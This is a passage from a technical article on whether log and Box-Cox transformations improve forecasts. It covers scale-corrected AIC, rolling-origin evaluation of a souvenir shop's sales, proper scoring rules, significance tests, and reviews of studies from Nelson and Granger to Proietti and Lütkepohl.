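**Remaining autocorrelation.** On the log scale, the correlation between one month's residual and the next is 0.51, well outside the range of about ±0.24 expected by chance. Growth above the average tends to continue for several months. The model ignores this, so a different λ is unlikely to remove the autocorrelation. A Little Book of R fitted a richer model, Holt-Winters exponential smoothing, to the same logarithms. This model keeps updating its estimates of level, trend and seasonality. The Ljung-Box test, which combines many autocorrelations into one statistic, then gave 17.5 over 20 lags (p = 0.62), so there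 was little sign of remaining autocorrelation.

Passing all four checks doesn't prove that the forecasts are good. The University of New Mexico's *Evaluating forecast accuracy* notes that fitted values are often not true forecasts, because the model's parameters are estimated from the whole series.

### A false win for logarithms

Software reports a fit statistic for each model, and comparing these across scales is a common mistake. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is 2k − 2ℓ, where k is the number of estimated parameters and ℓ the log-likelihood. Lower is better. R-bloggers' *Comparing additive and multiplicative regressions using AIC in R* fits US gross national product (GNP) to employment, with and without taking the logarithm of GNP:

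| | AIC as reported | AIC on the original scale |
|---|---|---|
| GNP | 142.8 | 142.8 |
| Logarithm of GNP | −44.6 | 145.1 |

The logarithm is worse by 2.3 points when both values refer to GNP itself, although it appears better by 187 points before this correction. The correction adds 2 Σ ln y, which is the Jacobian term from Section 3 multiplied by −2. Without it, the ranking depends on the unit of measurement, as it did for the residual variances in that section.

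A researcher made the same mistake and was puzzled by their models' AICs of 19,760, 18,703 and −7,862. Ripley (2006), in *AIC for lognormal model*, replied that the last figure was for the logged data.

For the souvenir shop, the reported AICs are 1,454.6 without a transformation and −8.6 with logarithms. The corrected value for logarithms is 1,339.5, so they still lower the AIC, but by 115 points rather than 1,463.

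Log scores, the logarithms of the forecast density at the observed values, need the same correction because a density per dollar and a density per unit of ln y have different units. Forecast errors on different scales can't be compared directly either. For example, an error of 0.2 on the log scale can't be called smaller than an error of 4,000 dollars.

AICs may not be comparable even when the data are on the same scale. Hyndman shows in *AIC calculations* that the same regression can have an AIC of 275.6 or −8.2, depending on whether the software includes a constant in the AIC formula. It is safest to compute every AIC with the same formula.

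### Rolling-origin evaluation on the original scale

The rolling-origin procedure from Section 4 avoids these problems because it compares back-transformed forecasts with later observations in the original units. The forecaster should choose the first forecast date, the horizons and the error measure before looking at any results.

The test must always include the untransformed model. Otherwise, the forecaster can learn which transformation is best but not whether any of them is worth using. The forecaster should also select a model separately for each scale, since the right ARIMA model can change with λ.

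For the souvenir shop, forecasting the next twelve months from the end of each year from 1989 to 1992 gives 48 errors per method. A fuller test would move the starting point forward one month at a time and report each horizon separately. That would change little with this model, because every forecast up to twelve months ahead starts from the value a year earlier.

| | Untransformed | Logarithm, uncorrected | Logarithm, mean-corrected |
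|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 7,128 | 5,333 | 5,290 |
| Mean absolute error | 4,206 | 3,334 | 3,386 |

Logarithms reduced the error by about a quarter on the first measure and a fifth on the second. The mean correction, which is the lognormal factor from Section 5 computed from the training residuals at each date, raised the forecasts by only about 3%. As theory predicts, it lowered the squared error and raised the absolute error, but with only 48 months of data, such small differences could easily have been reversed by chance.

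### Matching the forecast to the loss

Gneiting argues that an evaluation is meaningful only if the forecasters know the loss function in advance, or if the evaluator asks for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and uses a loss function whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports that quantity. The table applies this to the earlier sales example, where the forecast distribution is lognormal with a median of 100 and a log-scale standard deviation of 0.5. In the table, x is the point forecast and y is the outcome.

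| Loss | Best forecast | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, (x − y)² | Mean | 113 |
| Absolute error, \|x − y\| | Median | 100 |
| Squared error of logarithms, (ln x − ln y)² | Exponential of the mean logarithm | 100 |
| Pinball loss at 90% | 90% quantile | 190 |
| Absolute percentage error, \|x − y\|/y | Median after weighting the density by 1/y | 78 |
| Relative error, \|x − y\|/x | Median after weighting the density by y | 128 |

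Pinball loss for the 90% quantile is 0.9 per unit of error when the forecast is too low and 0.1 when it is too high. It suits a planner for whom running out costs nine times as much per unit as overstocking.

The third row is an example of a general result. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025) prove in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions* that the forecast g⁻¹(E[g(y)]), not the mean of y, minimises expected squared error on any transformed scale g. If the transformed forecast distribution is symmetric, this forecast is the median of y. A model trained on squared log errors therefore needs a mean correction before a forecaster judges it by squared error in dollars.

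A good transformation can look bad if the back-transformed forecast is not corrected from the median to the mean. Suppose the logarithm is exactly the right transformation, the median is 100 and the log-scale standard deviation is 1, which makes the mean about 165. The mean-corrected forecast has an expected squared error of about 46,700, which is the variance. The uncorrected forecast has about 50,900, because it is 65 below the mean and this adds 65². A rival forecast that is randomly either 50 above or 50 below the mean has about 49,200. The rival therefore has a lower expected squared error than the uncorrected forecast, even though the log model has the right distribution, but its expected absolute error is higher.

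Percentage errors can favour whichever transformation forecasts too low, because they give better scores to forecasts below the median. They were the most widely used measure in three of the four business surveys that Gneiting lists, with shares of 44% to 52%. *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* recommends the logarithm of the ratio of prediction to outcome, which treats forecasts of half and double the outcome as equally large errors.

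### Checking the whole forecast distribution

A forecaster who needs prediction intervals should first count how many outcomes fall inside them, with the misses below and above counted separately. For the souvenir shop, each interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.28 or 1.96 standard deviations of the training residuals, with the endpoints back-transformed where necessary:

| | 80% interval: coverage | Missed below / above | 95% interval: coverage | Missed below / above |
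|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | 69% | 5 / 10 | 83% | 2 / 6 |
| Logarithm | 79% | 7 / 3 | 92% | 3 / 1 |

Taking logarithms brought the coverage of the 95% intervals much closer to 95%. The untransformed model's intervals missed all four Decembers because they were only as wide in December as in February. The log model's intervals missed only December 1990.

Counting the outcomes below and above the intervals separately also shows a fault that overall coverage does not. All seven outcomes below the log model's 80% intervals came in 1990 and 1991, and all three above them came in 1992. The model's growth forecasts were off for months at a time, as one might expect from the autocorrelation of its residuals.

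The probability integral transform (PIT) extends this check to the whole distribution. It is F(y), the probability that the forecast gave to values up to the observed one. If the forecasts are right, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A U-shaped histogram means that the forecast distributions are too narrow, a hump means that they are too wide, and a slope means that they are too high or too low. An increasing transformation doesn't change the PIT, so it's the same on either scale. With 48 forecasts, each fifth of the range should contain about 9.6:

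| PIT | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | 8 | 8 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Logarithm | 9 | 10 | 7 | 14 | 8 |

A third of the outcomes fell in the top fifth of the untransformed model's distributions, so its forecasts were often too low. The log model's histogram is flatter. But a flat histogram does not guarantee useful forecasts, because a model that always issued the long-run distribution of a stable series would also produce one.

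The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures accuracy and calibration together, in the units of the data:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where 1[x ≥ y] is 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For a point forecast, it reduces to the absolute error. For a distribution, it is lower when the probability is concentrated near the outcome. It is a proper score, which means that no forecaster can expect to improve it by reporting something other than their honest distribution.

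In December 1993, the shop sold $104,661 of goods. The untransformed model had forecast $84,123 with a standard deviation of $5,548, giving a CRPS of about 17,400. The log model's median forecast was $106,960, but its CRPS was about 6,100 because its distribution was wide. Over all 48 months, the average CRPS was about 3,310 without a transformation and 2,430 with logarithms, a reduction of 27%.

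### Could the difference be luck?

The log model did not win every year. These are the mean absolute errors of its uncorrected forecasts and of the untransformed model:

| | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untransformed | 2,105 | 2,998 | 6,835 | 4,886 | 4,206 |
| Logarithm | 3,796 | 2,280 | 5,177 | 2,085 | 3,334 |

Annual sales grew by only 3% in 1990, after two years of rapid growth. The log model, fitted to the earlier data, forecast a 41% rise for every month, which led to an especially large error in December.

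The Diebold-Mariano test asks whether an average difference in loss is larger than chance would explain. Let dⱼ be the difference between two methods' losses for forecast j, d̄ the average of J such differences and cₖ their autocovariance at lag k. The statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(V/J), with V = c₀ + 2 Σ (1 − k/J) cₖ.

The sum allows for correlated losses. Forecasts made h periods ahead from neighbouring dates share many of the same shocks, so their errors are correlated, and ignoring this makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Proietti and Lütkepohl included lags up to h − 1, or up to 3 at short horizons. They also used Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold's small-sample correction, which adjusts the statistic and compares it to a t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom.

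For the souvenir shop, it is safer to treat each year's average as one observation, because errors within a year are closely related. The average advantage of logarithms is 872 dollars with a standard error of 954. The corrected statistic is 0.91, below the 2.35 required for a one-sided test at the 5% level with four observations. Even treating all 48 months as independent would give only 1.57, against a threshold of 1.68. The evaluation alone therefore can't rule out chance. The residual checks, the corrected AIC and the better coverage also favour logarithms, but they all use the same seven years of data.

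Testing only the best of many candidates makes a false positive more likely. Proietti and Lütkepohl picked the most accurate of seven transformed forecasts for each series and tested only that one against the untransformed benchmark. If all seven were no better than the benchmark and their errors were independent, at least one would pass a 5% test about 30% of the time. Forecasts from similar values of λ are far from independent, so the true rate is lower, but probably above 5%. To address this, a forecaster can choose the candidate in an early period and test it in a later one, as Shang did (Section 4), or use a test such as Halbert White's "reality check", which estimates how large the largest of several accuracy gains would be by chance.

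### Should the scoring itself use logarithms?

When the souvenir shop's forecasts are scored in dollars, the four Decembers account for 72% of the untransformed model's total squared error and 66% of the uncorrected log model's. The log model's advantage shrinks from 21% to 9% when the models are scored by the average absolute error of the logarithms (0.192 for the log model, 0.212 for the untransformed one). This comparison is valid because both models' forecasts are converted to the same scale before scoring.

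Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, argue for adding this kind of score when evaluating epidemic forecasts. They give three reasons:

- **Relative error.** The absolute difference between two logarithms is close to a percentage error when the forecast is near the outcome. The CRPS on the log scale extends this to whole distributions.
- **Growth rates.** Epidemics grow roughly exponentially. If a forecast misjudges the average growth rate by ε over t weeks, its log error is εt in either direction. On the original scale, underestimating growth costs less than overestimating it by the same amount, by a factor of e^(−εt). With ε = 0.1 and t = 4, the error is a third smaller.
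- **Comparable weight.** If the standard deviation of an outcome is proportional to its mean, the expected CRPS of a perfect forecaster is also proportional to the mean. Large countries and epidemic peaks then dominate the average. Taking logarithms makes the expected score roughly constant.

They tested the third reason on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The data ran from March 2021 to December 2022 and covered seven models, 32 locations and horizons of one to four weeks. Across the horizons, the scores of the Hub's combined forecast rose with the median forecast raised to a power between 0.83 and 0.89. This is closer to 1, which would point to the logarithm, than to 0.5, which would point to the square root. Expected scores for case forecasts of 10 and 100,000 differed by a factor of about 2 on the log scale but by more than 10 on the square-root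 scale.

The choice of scale changed the models' rankings, mostly through the averaging of scores across outcomes. For any single outcome, the models usually kept a similar order. On the original scale, overshooting a peak hurt a model's score most, while on the log scale, missing a rise from low numbers mattered more. The Hub's combined forecast was the best on both scales.

The main objection to log scores is that they may give too little weight to errors when values are large. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) favour scores that give large outbreaks more weight, because large outbreaks matter most for public health. A shopkeeper can make the same argument about December, when a 20% error costs far more than in February. Bosse and colleagues accept that the choice of score depends on the user, and present log scores as a complement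 to scores on the original scale. They also suggest a weighted sum of the two.

Small counts are another difficulty. Bosse and colleagues used ln(y + 1) to allow for zeros, and the added constant affects how much weight each location receives. When the constant was 0.001 instead of 1, the smallest locations received the most weight. The constant makes little difference for values more than about five times its size. The Hub's simple baseline model did worse on the log scale partly because its intervals often reached zero, which is very far from the median in relative terms.

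Their data were also cleaner than forecasters normally have. They removed about 13% of observations as anomalies and a few wildly wrong forecasts, so the results show less about how the scores behave when data are bad.

A forecaster has to take logarithms of the forecasts and observations before computing the CRPS, because taking the logarithm of the CRPS itself makes the score improper. In one simulation, the true log-scale standard deviation was 1, but a forecaster could get the best expected score by reporting 0.9 and so overstating their certainty.

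### Rivals that keep the original scale

A model can allow for skewness and growing variance without transforming the data. Generalised linear models with a log link are the best-known example. They set

ln E[y] = a + bx,

where x is an input such as the month, and then assume a skewed distribution around that mean. The gamma distribution suits positive values and has a standard deviation proportional to its mean. The negative binomial suits counts, with variance μ + μ²/θ for a mean of μ, where θ controls the extra spread. It can also give zero a realistic probability. With μ = 2 and θ = 1, for example, zero has a probability of one third.

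A regression on logged data models the mean of the logarithm, E[ln y] = a + bx, whereas a log-link model uses the logarithm of the mean, ln E[y] = a + bx. Suppose sales are 100 in two successive Junes, and 50 and 200 in two successive Decembers. The mean logarithm is ln 100 for both months, so the regression on logged data estimates no seasonal effect. Mean sales are 100 in June and 125 in December, so the log-link model gives a December figure 25% higher.

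A log-link model estimates the mean directly and needs no correction, so it is a natural alternative to a log transformation when the user wants means or totals. If the log-scale errors have the same distribution in every period, the two approaches differ only by a constant, which the mean correction supplies. If the spread varies, as in this example, the estimated effects also differ. The log-link model still needs the right distribution to give accurate intervals. With a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 50, the 95% interval is 27 to 219 for a gamma distribution and 35 to 226 for a lognormal one.

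For exponential smoothing, the R function *adam* also offers gamma, inverse Gaussian and lognormal errors, among others. According to R-bloggers' *The first draft of "Forecasting and Analytics with ADAM"* (2022), gamma is the default for models with multiplicative errors, because a normal distribution might produce negative values when volumes are low.

These competing models belong in the same rolling-origin evaluation, with the same error measures. AIC is less reliable for this comparison. It can compare a gamma and a lognormal model of the same values if both likelihoods refer to the original scale, but not a negative binomial and a lognormal model, because the negative binomial likelihood consists of probabilities and the lognormal likelihood consists of densities. notstatschat's *AIC and combined discrete/continuous models* (2025) warns that software will produce a number for such comparisons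 even though it is meaningless.

For the souvenir shop, a gamma model with a log link multiplies last year's sales by the average of all past year-on-year ratios, which for this simple model is the same as Duan's smearing estimate from Section 5. The factors at the four forecast dates are 1.448, 1.325, 1.314 and 1.363, and the resulting forecasts are all within 0.1% of the mean-corrected log forecasts. The two methods agree because the log-scale residuals are nearly symmetric and their spread is fairly stable. A larger gap would be a reason to recheck the shape of the residuals.

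## Do transformations make forecasts more accurate?

Since the 1970s, studies of real series have produced conflicting results on whether transformations make forecasts more accurate. Average gains have usually been small, but transformations have made forecasts much more accurate for some individual series and much less accurate for others.

### The dispute over one sales series

The argument began in 1973, when Christopher Chatfield and David Prothero fitted a seasonal ARIMA model to the logarithms of the 77 months of engineering sales from Section 3 and found its forecasts unsatisfactory. Hopwood and colleagues recount that several discussants of the paper blamed the logarithm. One of them, Granville Tunnicliffe Wilson, estimated λ at 0.34 by maximum likelihood and obtained better forecasts. Box and Jenkins also favoured a power transformation, but Chatfield and Prothero thought it added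 too little precision to justify the complication.

A logarithm can harm forecasts of a seasonal series by exaggerating its future peaks. By the slope approximation from Section 1, a fixed seasonal effect on the transformed scale becomes a swing proportional to m^(1−λ) on the original scale, where m is the level of the series. If the level doubles, the swing doubles under a logarithm (λ = 0) but grows by only 58% under Wilson's estimate of λ = 0.34. If that estimate is right, a log model makes the swing 27% too large after a doubling. The estimate lies inside the 95% interval that Guerrero and Perera later found for this series (Section 3).

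### Twenty-one series, then fifty

Nelson and Granger pointed out that the whole published argument rested on single series. They therefore compared five methods on their 21 US economic series. They held back the last 20 values of each and forecast up to ten steps ahead, which gave 20 forecasts at one step but only 11 at ten. The table shows how often each method had the lowest root mean squared error (RMSE), and its average RMSE relative to no transformation:

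| Method | Series on which it was best, at 1 / 5 / 10 steps | Relative RMSE, at 1 / 5 / 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated λ, uncorrected | 3 / 1 / 1 | 0.997 / 1.004 / 1.040 |
| Estimated λ, mean-corrected | 1 / 2 / 3 | 0.997 / 0.994 / 0.998 |
| Logarithm, uncorrected | 4 / 2 / 0 | 0.984 / 0.950 / 0.927 |
| Logarithm, mean-corrected | 9 / 11 / 13 | 0.987 / 0.967 / 0.982 |
| No transformation | 4 / 5 / 4 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

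(The averages are geometric means over the 21 series.)

The largest average gain in accuracy was under 2% for forecasts one step ahead. At ten steps ahead, uncorrected log forecasts improved accuracy by 7%, but that figure is much less certain because it is based on 11 overlapping forecasts per series.

At ten steps, the log forecast with the mean correction beat the uncorrected one on 14 of the 21 series, but its average RMSE was 6% higher. It must have been much less accurate on some of the other seven. If its RMSE had been 2% lower on each of the 14, for example, it would have been about 24% higher on average on the rest. Many of these series had residuals with very fat tails, for which the normal-theory correction is unreliable.

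Later papers have simplified this result. Proietti and Lütkepohl, for example, cite the study as showing that uncorrected forecasts perform better, although Nelson and Granger themselves called the correction "somewhat worthwhile".

Estimating λ gave less accurate forecasts than taking logarithms. Nelson and Granger's simulations suggest that noise in the estimate was part of the reason. When the true λ was 0.5, forecasts that used the true value beat those that used an estimate. When the true λ was 1, estimating it barely reduced accuracy, while taking logarithms made the forecasts worse.

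Nelson and Granger concluded that the gains did not justify the "extra inconvenience, effort and cost". Computing now costs almost nothing, so even a 2% gain might be worth having if it were reliable. But they also found none of the differences consistently convincing.

Hopwood, McKeown and Newbold reached a more favourable conclusion in 1981 from 50 quarterly series of corporate earnings per share. Including λ in the ARIMA model improved the forecasts on average, but using the logarithm indiscriminately was a poor strategy. In a later summary, they call the improvement noticeable but give no figure for it.

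The choice of data may explain much of the disagreement. Nelson and Granger chose their series, which ranged from stock prices to unemployment, in what they called a fairly haphazard fashion. Hopwood and colleagues studied only earnings series, and turned to transformations because many of these showed strong signs of unequal error variance. A transformation had more to correct in the earnings data, so those results may not apply to other kinds of series.

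### When do logarithms help?

Lütkepohl and Xu (2009), in *The Role of the Log Transformation in Forecasting Economic Variables*, looked for the conditions under which logarithms help. They simulated series of 40 observations, with 10,000 repetitions for each setting. In the first experiment, logarithms were the right choice, because each change in ln y equalled a constant ν plus ρ times the previous change plus a normal shock of constant variance. The table shows the mean squared error of uncorrected log forecasts four steps ahead, divided by that of forecasts from the untransformed series:

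| Standard deviation of the shock | ρ | ν = 0 | ν = 0.01 | ν = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 1.04 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| 3.2% | 0 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 0.93 |
| 3.2% | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.025 |

In the last cell, leaving the data untransformed makes the squared error 40 times as large. But growth in that setting is extreme. It averages ν/(1 − ρ), or 0.2 per period on the log scale, so the level typically rises about 3,000-fold over 40 periods. Few analysts would model such a series without taking logarithms.

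The settings with ρ = 0 and ν = 0.02 are closer to ordinary economic data, since growth averages 2% per period. In these settings, forecasting without logarithms multiplies the squared error by 2.3 if the shocks are small, but by only 1.07 if they are large. Without growth, logarithms usually make little difference.

In the second experiment, the changes in y itself followed this kind of model, so the variance was already stable. Taking logarithms now increased the squared error in every setting, by up to 94% for forecasts one step ahead and by up to 6.5 times for forecasts four steps ahead.

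Lütkepohl and Xu attribute such losses to the failure to stabilise the variance, but in the worst case the shape of the trend probably matters more. In that case, the level rises in a nearly straight line from about 1.7 to 3.0, with shocks of only 0.01. A log model that projects the average past growth rate forecasts a rise of 0.18 over the next four periods, while the true average rise is 0.13. The gap of 0.05 is more than three times the standard deviation of the unavoidable forecast error. Their fitted models could also use recent changes, which would recover part of this loss.

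### Stock prices, output and consumption

Lütkepohl and Xu then compared the same methods on real data. They varied the start of the estimation sample and the forecast period, and updated each model as new observations arrived. These are the lowest and highest ratios of squared errors, where values below 1 favour logarithms:

| Data | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nine stock indices, up to 6 months ahead | 0.74 (Dow Jones) | 1.24 (Euro Stoxx) |
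| GDP in seven countries, up to 4 quarters ahead | 0.09 (Belgium) | 1.52 (Denmark) |
| Consumption in seven countries, up to 4 quarters ahead | 0.14 (Canada) | 7.82 (United Kingdom) |

Logarithms won most of the stock-index comparisons, but this may say more about the direction of the market than about the variance. Many of the fitted models simply added the average past change to the latest value. If a series has moved from y₀ to y over n periods, the untransformed model adds (y − y₀)/n each period, while the log model adds about y × ln(y/y₀)/n. Because ln x is never less than 1 − 1/x, the log forecast is never the lower of the two. The difference depends on how far the series has moved:

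| Last value ÷ first value | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log model's forecast change ÷ untransformed model's | 0.69 | 1.09 | 1.39 | 1.65 | 2.56 |

(In the first column both models forecast a fall, and the log model forecasts a smaller one.)

Logarithms should therefore do well when prices rise strongly during the test and badly when they fall. Log forecasts had the higher squared error in 42 of 54 comparisons for test periods beginning in 2001, which included a long market downturn, but in only 4 of 108 for those beginning in 2003 or 2005. Rising prices may also have helped logarithms in Nelson and Granger's study, because the held-out data ended in 1974, when inflation was high, and many of the series were in current dollars.

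The GDP results depend heavily on the test period too. With an estimation sample starting in 1980, the four-quarter ratio for Belgium was 0.09 in 2003–2006 but 0.82 in 2000–2006. The shorter period contains only 13 overlapping forecasts at each horizon, so a few good quarters could produce an extreme ratio. Denmark's ratio of 1.52 was not statistically significant. Japan was the only country where untransformed GDP gave significantly better forecasts in some comparisons.

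British consumption is the clearest case of logarithms making forecasts worse. They multiplied the squared error by 1.6 to 7.8 across all horizons and combinations of sample and test period. The quarterly changes became more variable over time in pounds but less variable on the log scale, which suggests a λ between 0 and 1. Lütkepohl and Xu did not try one. The trend may also have contributed, because the data are in current prices and a log model fitted from 1980 carries forward the growth rates of a high-inflation period. Starting the sample in 1990 reduced the error ratio at the four-quarter horizon for 2000–2006 from 5.2 to 3.8, which is still a large loss of accuracy.

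Whether a transformation improves accuracy can also depend on the quantity being forecast. Proietti and Lütkepohl report that Lütkepohl and Xu later found that untransformed price indices gave more accurate forecasts of annual inflation than their logarithms did.

### A test on 530 monthly series

Proietti and Lütkepohl ran a much larger comparison on the 530 series of industrial production and retail turnover from Section 3. Each model used a moving window of six or ten years and predicted the change from the same month a year earlier, allowing for trading days and Easter. They chose the number of lags separately for each window and λ.

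For every series, they compared forecasts from untransformed data with seven alternatives. Six came from the logarithm, the cube root and the square root, each with and without the mean correction. The seventh used the estimated λ, uncorrected. They picked the alternative with the lowest squared error and applied a one-sided Diebold-Mariano test at the 5% level:

| Months ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
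|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series with a significant gain | 97 | 84 | 72 | 46 | 37 | 41 |
| Share of all 530 | 18% | 16% | 14% | 9% | 7% | 8% |
| Winner used a fixed λ, uncorrected | 48 | 42 | 30 | 18 | 7 | 9 |
| Winner used a fixed λ, mean-corrected | 14 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 18 | 16 |
| Winner used the estimated λ | 35 | 30 | 28 | 13 | 12 | 16 |

The study's design favours transformation. Testing the best of seven candidates produces more than 5% false positives (Section 7), so the gains in 7% of series at twelve months could easily be chance. The gains in 18% of series at one month are less likely to be chance alone, although that figure probably overstates the true share. The test also covered only gains, so it does not show how many series a transformation would have made significantly worse.

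Using only the results for the estimated λ avoids the problem of choosing the best transformation after seeing the results. For forecasts one month ahead, the estimated λ gave a lower squared error than no transformation for 288 of the 530 series, or 54%, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

Among the 97 series with significant one-month gains, the logarithm was best for 44, the cube root for 15 and the square root for 3. An estimated λ was best for the other 35, and it may have been close to zero in some of those cases. These results suggest that when a transformation helps a monthly production or sales series, a logarithm is often enough.

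### Could the gains have been predicted?

If only a minority of series benefit, a forecaster needs a way to identify them. Proietti and Lütkepohl's rule recommends a transformation when the 95% interval for λ excludes 1. Their own table allows a check of this rule against the one-month forecasts:

| Rule's recommendation | Significant gain | No significant gain | Share with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
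| Transform (99 series) | 29 | 70 | 29% |
| Leave untransformed (431 series) | 69 | 362 | 16% |

The rule's recommendation is somewhat informative, since a gain is almost twice as likely when the rule favours a transformation (p = 0.007 in a test of independence). Proietti and Lütkepohl put the rule's success rate at 72% and call it a valuable tool.

By the figures in the table, never transforming would have been right for 432 series (82%), more than the 29 + 362 = 391 (74%) for which the rule is right. Even where the rule recommends a transformation, most series show no significant gain. The rule also estimated λ from the whole series, including the test period, an advantage a real forecaster would not have.

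Counting correct decisions gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, which may understate the rule's value. The rule makes 70 unnecessary transformations and misses 69 gains, while never transforming misses all 98. If a missed gain is k times as bad as an unnecessary transformation, the rule is better than never transforming when 70 + 69k is less than 98k, so k must exceed about 2.4. An unnecessary transformation may do very little harm to accuracy when λ is close to 1, but the British consumption series shows that a mistaken logarithm can do a great deal.

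### Competition data and larger models

Forecasting competitions offer a wider range of series. The M3 competition (2000) included 3,003 yearly, quarterly, monthly and other series, mostly from business and economics. *Data transforms with exponential smoothing methods of forecasting* (Beaumont, 2014) tested several transformations on many of them, applying some to the series and others to the prediction errors. On monthly data, some of the transformations did significantly better than no transformation. For annual and quarterly data, Beaumont reports a significant difference on a measure of the whole forecast distribution. This fits the evidence in Section 6 that a transformation can change the prediction intervals much more than the point forecasts.

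Exponential smoothing can also handle growing seasonal swings without a transformation, by using multiplicative components. Bergmeir (2014), in *Bagging Exponential Smoothing*, treated the two approaches as alternatives in experiments on M3 data. The software selected only from additive models after a Box-Cox transformation, but from the full set when no transformation was used. Because both approaches model the growing swings, a small difference in accuracy between them does not mean that the swings can be ignored.

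Economists also take logarithms in vector autoregressions, which predict several series together from their recent values. Mayr and Ulbricht (2007), in *Log versus level in VAR forecasting*, tested this habit on real GDP in four countries. They combined GDP with every possible set of up to five of 16 other variables, which gave 6,885 models per country. Each model forecast one to eight quarters ahead, once with logarithms and once without. The table compares the absolute errors, using mean-corrected log forecasts:

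| | United States | Japan | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untransformed model had the lower error | 56% | 49% | 53% | 56% |
| Untransformed model significantly better | 16% | 22% | 11% | 21% |
| Log model significantly better | 1% | 9% | 4% | 3% |
| Number of forecast dates | 97 | 97 | 18 | 89 |

Using uncorrected log forecasts hardly changed these results, even though such forecasts estimate the median, which absolute error should favour. Mayr and Ulbricht concluded that automatic use of logarithms was "at best harmless". They repeated this conclusion in a later version with the same main title and 42 million forecasts (Mayr and Ulbricht, 2015).

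The number of forecasts makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The first study's 16 million forecasts come from 6,885 models, each run at eight horizons and 301 forecast dates. All the models for a country predict the same GDP figures, so their errors are closely related, and the results depend on the histories of only four economies. If percentage growth slowed over the sample in these countries, a log model would tend to carry the faster early growth forward. US real GDP tripled over the period, and with a tripling, a simple trend model fitted to logs forecasts 65% more future growth than one fitted to the untransformed data. Vector autoregressions can adjust to recent changes, so the effect on them should be smaller.

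### Why the mean correction often fails to reduce squared error

The mean-corrected forecast has the lowest expected squared error in theory (Section 5), but the uncorrected forecast often does as well or better in practice. In Lütkepohl and Xu's simulations, correcting the log forecasts changed the squared error by between −0.2% and +5.9%, and usually increased it slightly.

Part of the explanation is that the correction can achieve very little when forecast errors are small. If the log-scale errors are normal and the forecaster knows the true model, the correction reduces the expected squared error as follows:

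| Log-scale standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in the forecast | 0.5% | 2.0% | 13.3% | 64.9% |
| Reduction in expected squared error | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.6% | 8.3% |

Short-range forecasts of output or consumption typically have errors of a few per cent, so even a perfect correction would be hard to detect.

Estimation error can easily outweigh such a small benefit. Suppose the estimated centre of the log forecast is normal around the true centre μ with variance τ², and the future error is independent of it with variance σ². Multiplying the uncorrected forecast by k gives the lowest expected squared error when

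k = e^((σ² − 3τ²)/2).

With no estimation error, the best multiplier is the usual e^(σ²/2). Estimation error lowers it because exponentiating a noisy estimate already raises the forecast on average, and a larger multiplier magnifies the forecast's errors. Once the estimation variance τ² exceeds a third of σ², the best multiplier is below 1.

For a random walk whose average growth is estimated from n past changes, τ²/σ² equals h/n at horizon h. With 60 months of history, the best adjustment on the log scale is 95% of the full correction one month ahead, 40% twelve months ahead and zero at twenty months. If the variance is small, the uncorrected forecast is more accurate than the fully corrected one beyond about ten months. This calculation measures errors relative to the latest level of the series. Squared errors in the original units give extra weight to the simulated series that rose furthest.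 The estimated growth rates of those series are too high by chance, so raising their forecasts further increases the error.

The variance in the correction formula is uncertain too, especially at long horizons. Bårdsen and Lütkepohl (2010), in *Forecasting Levels of log Variables in Vector Autoregressions*, point out that the estimated autoregressive coefficient of a random walk may exceed its true value of 1, which makes the estimated forecast variance grow too fast. If the one-step variance is 0.05, for example, the correct factor 16 steps ahead is 1.49. An estimated coefficient of 1.02 would raise the factor to 1.73.

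Bårdsen and Lütkepohl simulated a system of three series with 100 observations. The correction did not improve forecasts at any horizon for the stationary series, which keeps returning to a stable average. Uncorrected forecasts were generally better for the two series with permanent shocks, and their advantage grew with the horizon and the size of the shocks. For one of these two, a random walk, the correction slightly improved forecasts at short horizons.

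Bårdsen and Lütkepohl found a similar pattern in quarterly US investment and gross national product from 1947 to 1988. Miguel Ariño and Philip Hans Franses had reported large gains from the correction in a 2000 study of the same data, but they forecast from a single date and averaged the errors over 29 horizons, so one unusual period could have decided the result. When Bårdsen and Lütkepohl repeated the forecasts from successive dates over 65 quarters, the corrected and uncorrected forecasts were almost equally accurate at short horizons, and the uncorrected ones were more accurate at longer horizons.

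This does not hold for all data. In Proietti and Lütkepohl's table, corrected forecasts did better than uncorrected ones for 14 series and worse for 48 at one month, but better for 18 and worse for 7 at twelve months. The twelve-month result rests on few series and may be partly chance, although the correction should matter more at longer horizons if the model is good.

The correction always raises a log forecast, so its effect on accuracy for stock indices again depends on the test period. It reduced the squared error of six-month-ahead forecasts for Germany's DAX by 17% in 2005–2007, when the market was rising. For the Nasdaq, it increased the six-month squared error by 14% in 2001–2007, which included the downturn. Both figures come from models estimated on data starting in 1995.

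In *Bias corrections for exponentially transformed forecasts*, Demetrescu, Golosnoy and Titova (2020) compared several corrections using simulations and data on realised volatility, a measure of how much an asset's price moved, calculated from its returns within the day. No correction was best in every case.

A bias correction that barely changes the squared error for single periods can still matter when forecasts are added up, because the bias accumulates (Section 5).

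## Do neural and pretrained forecasting models need these transformations?

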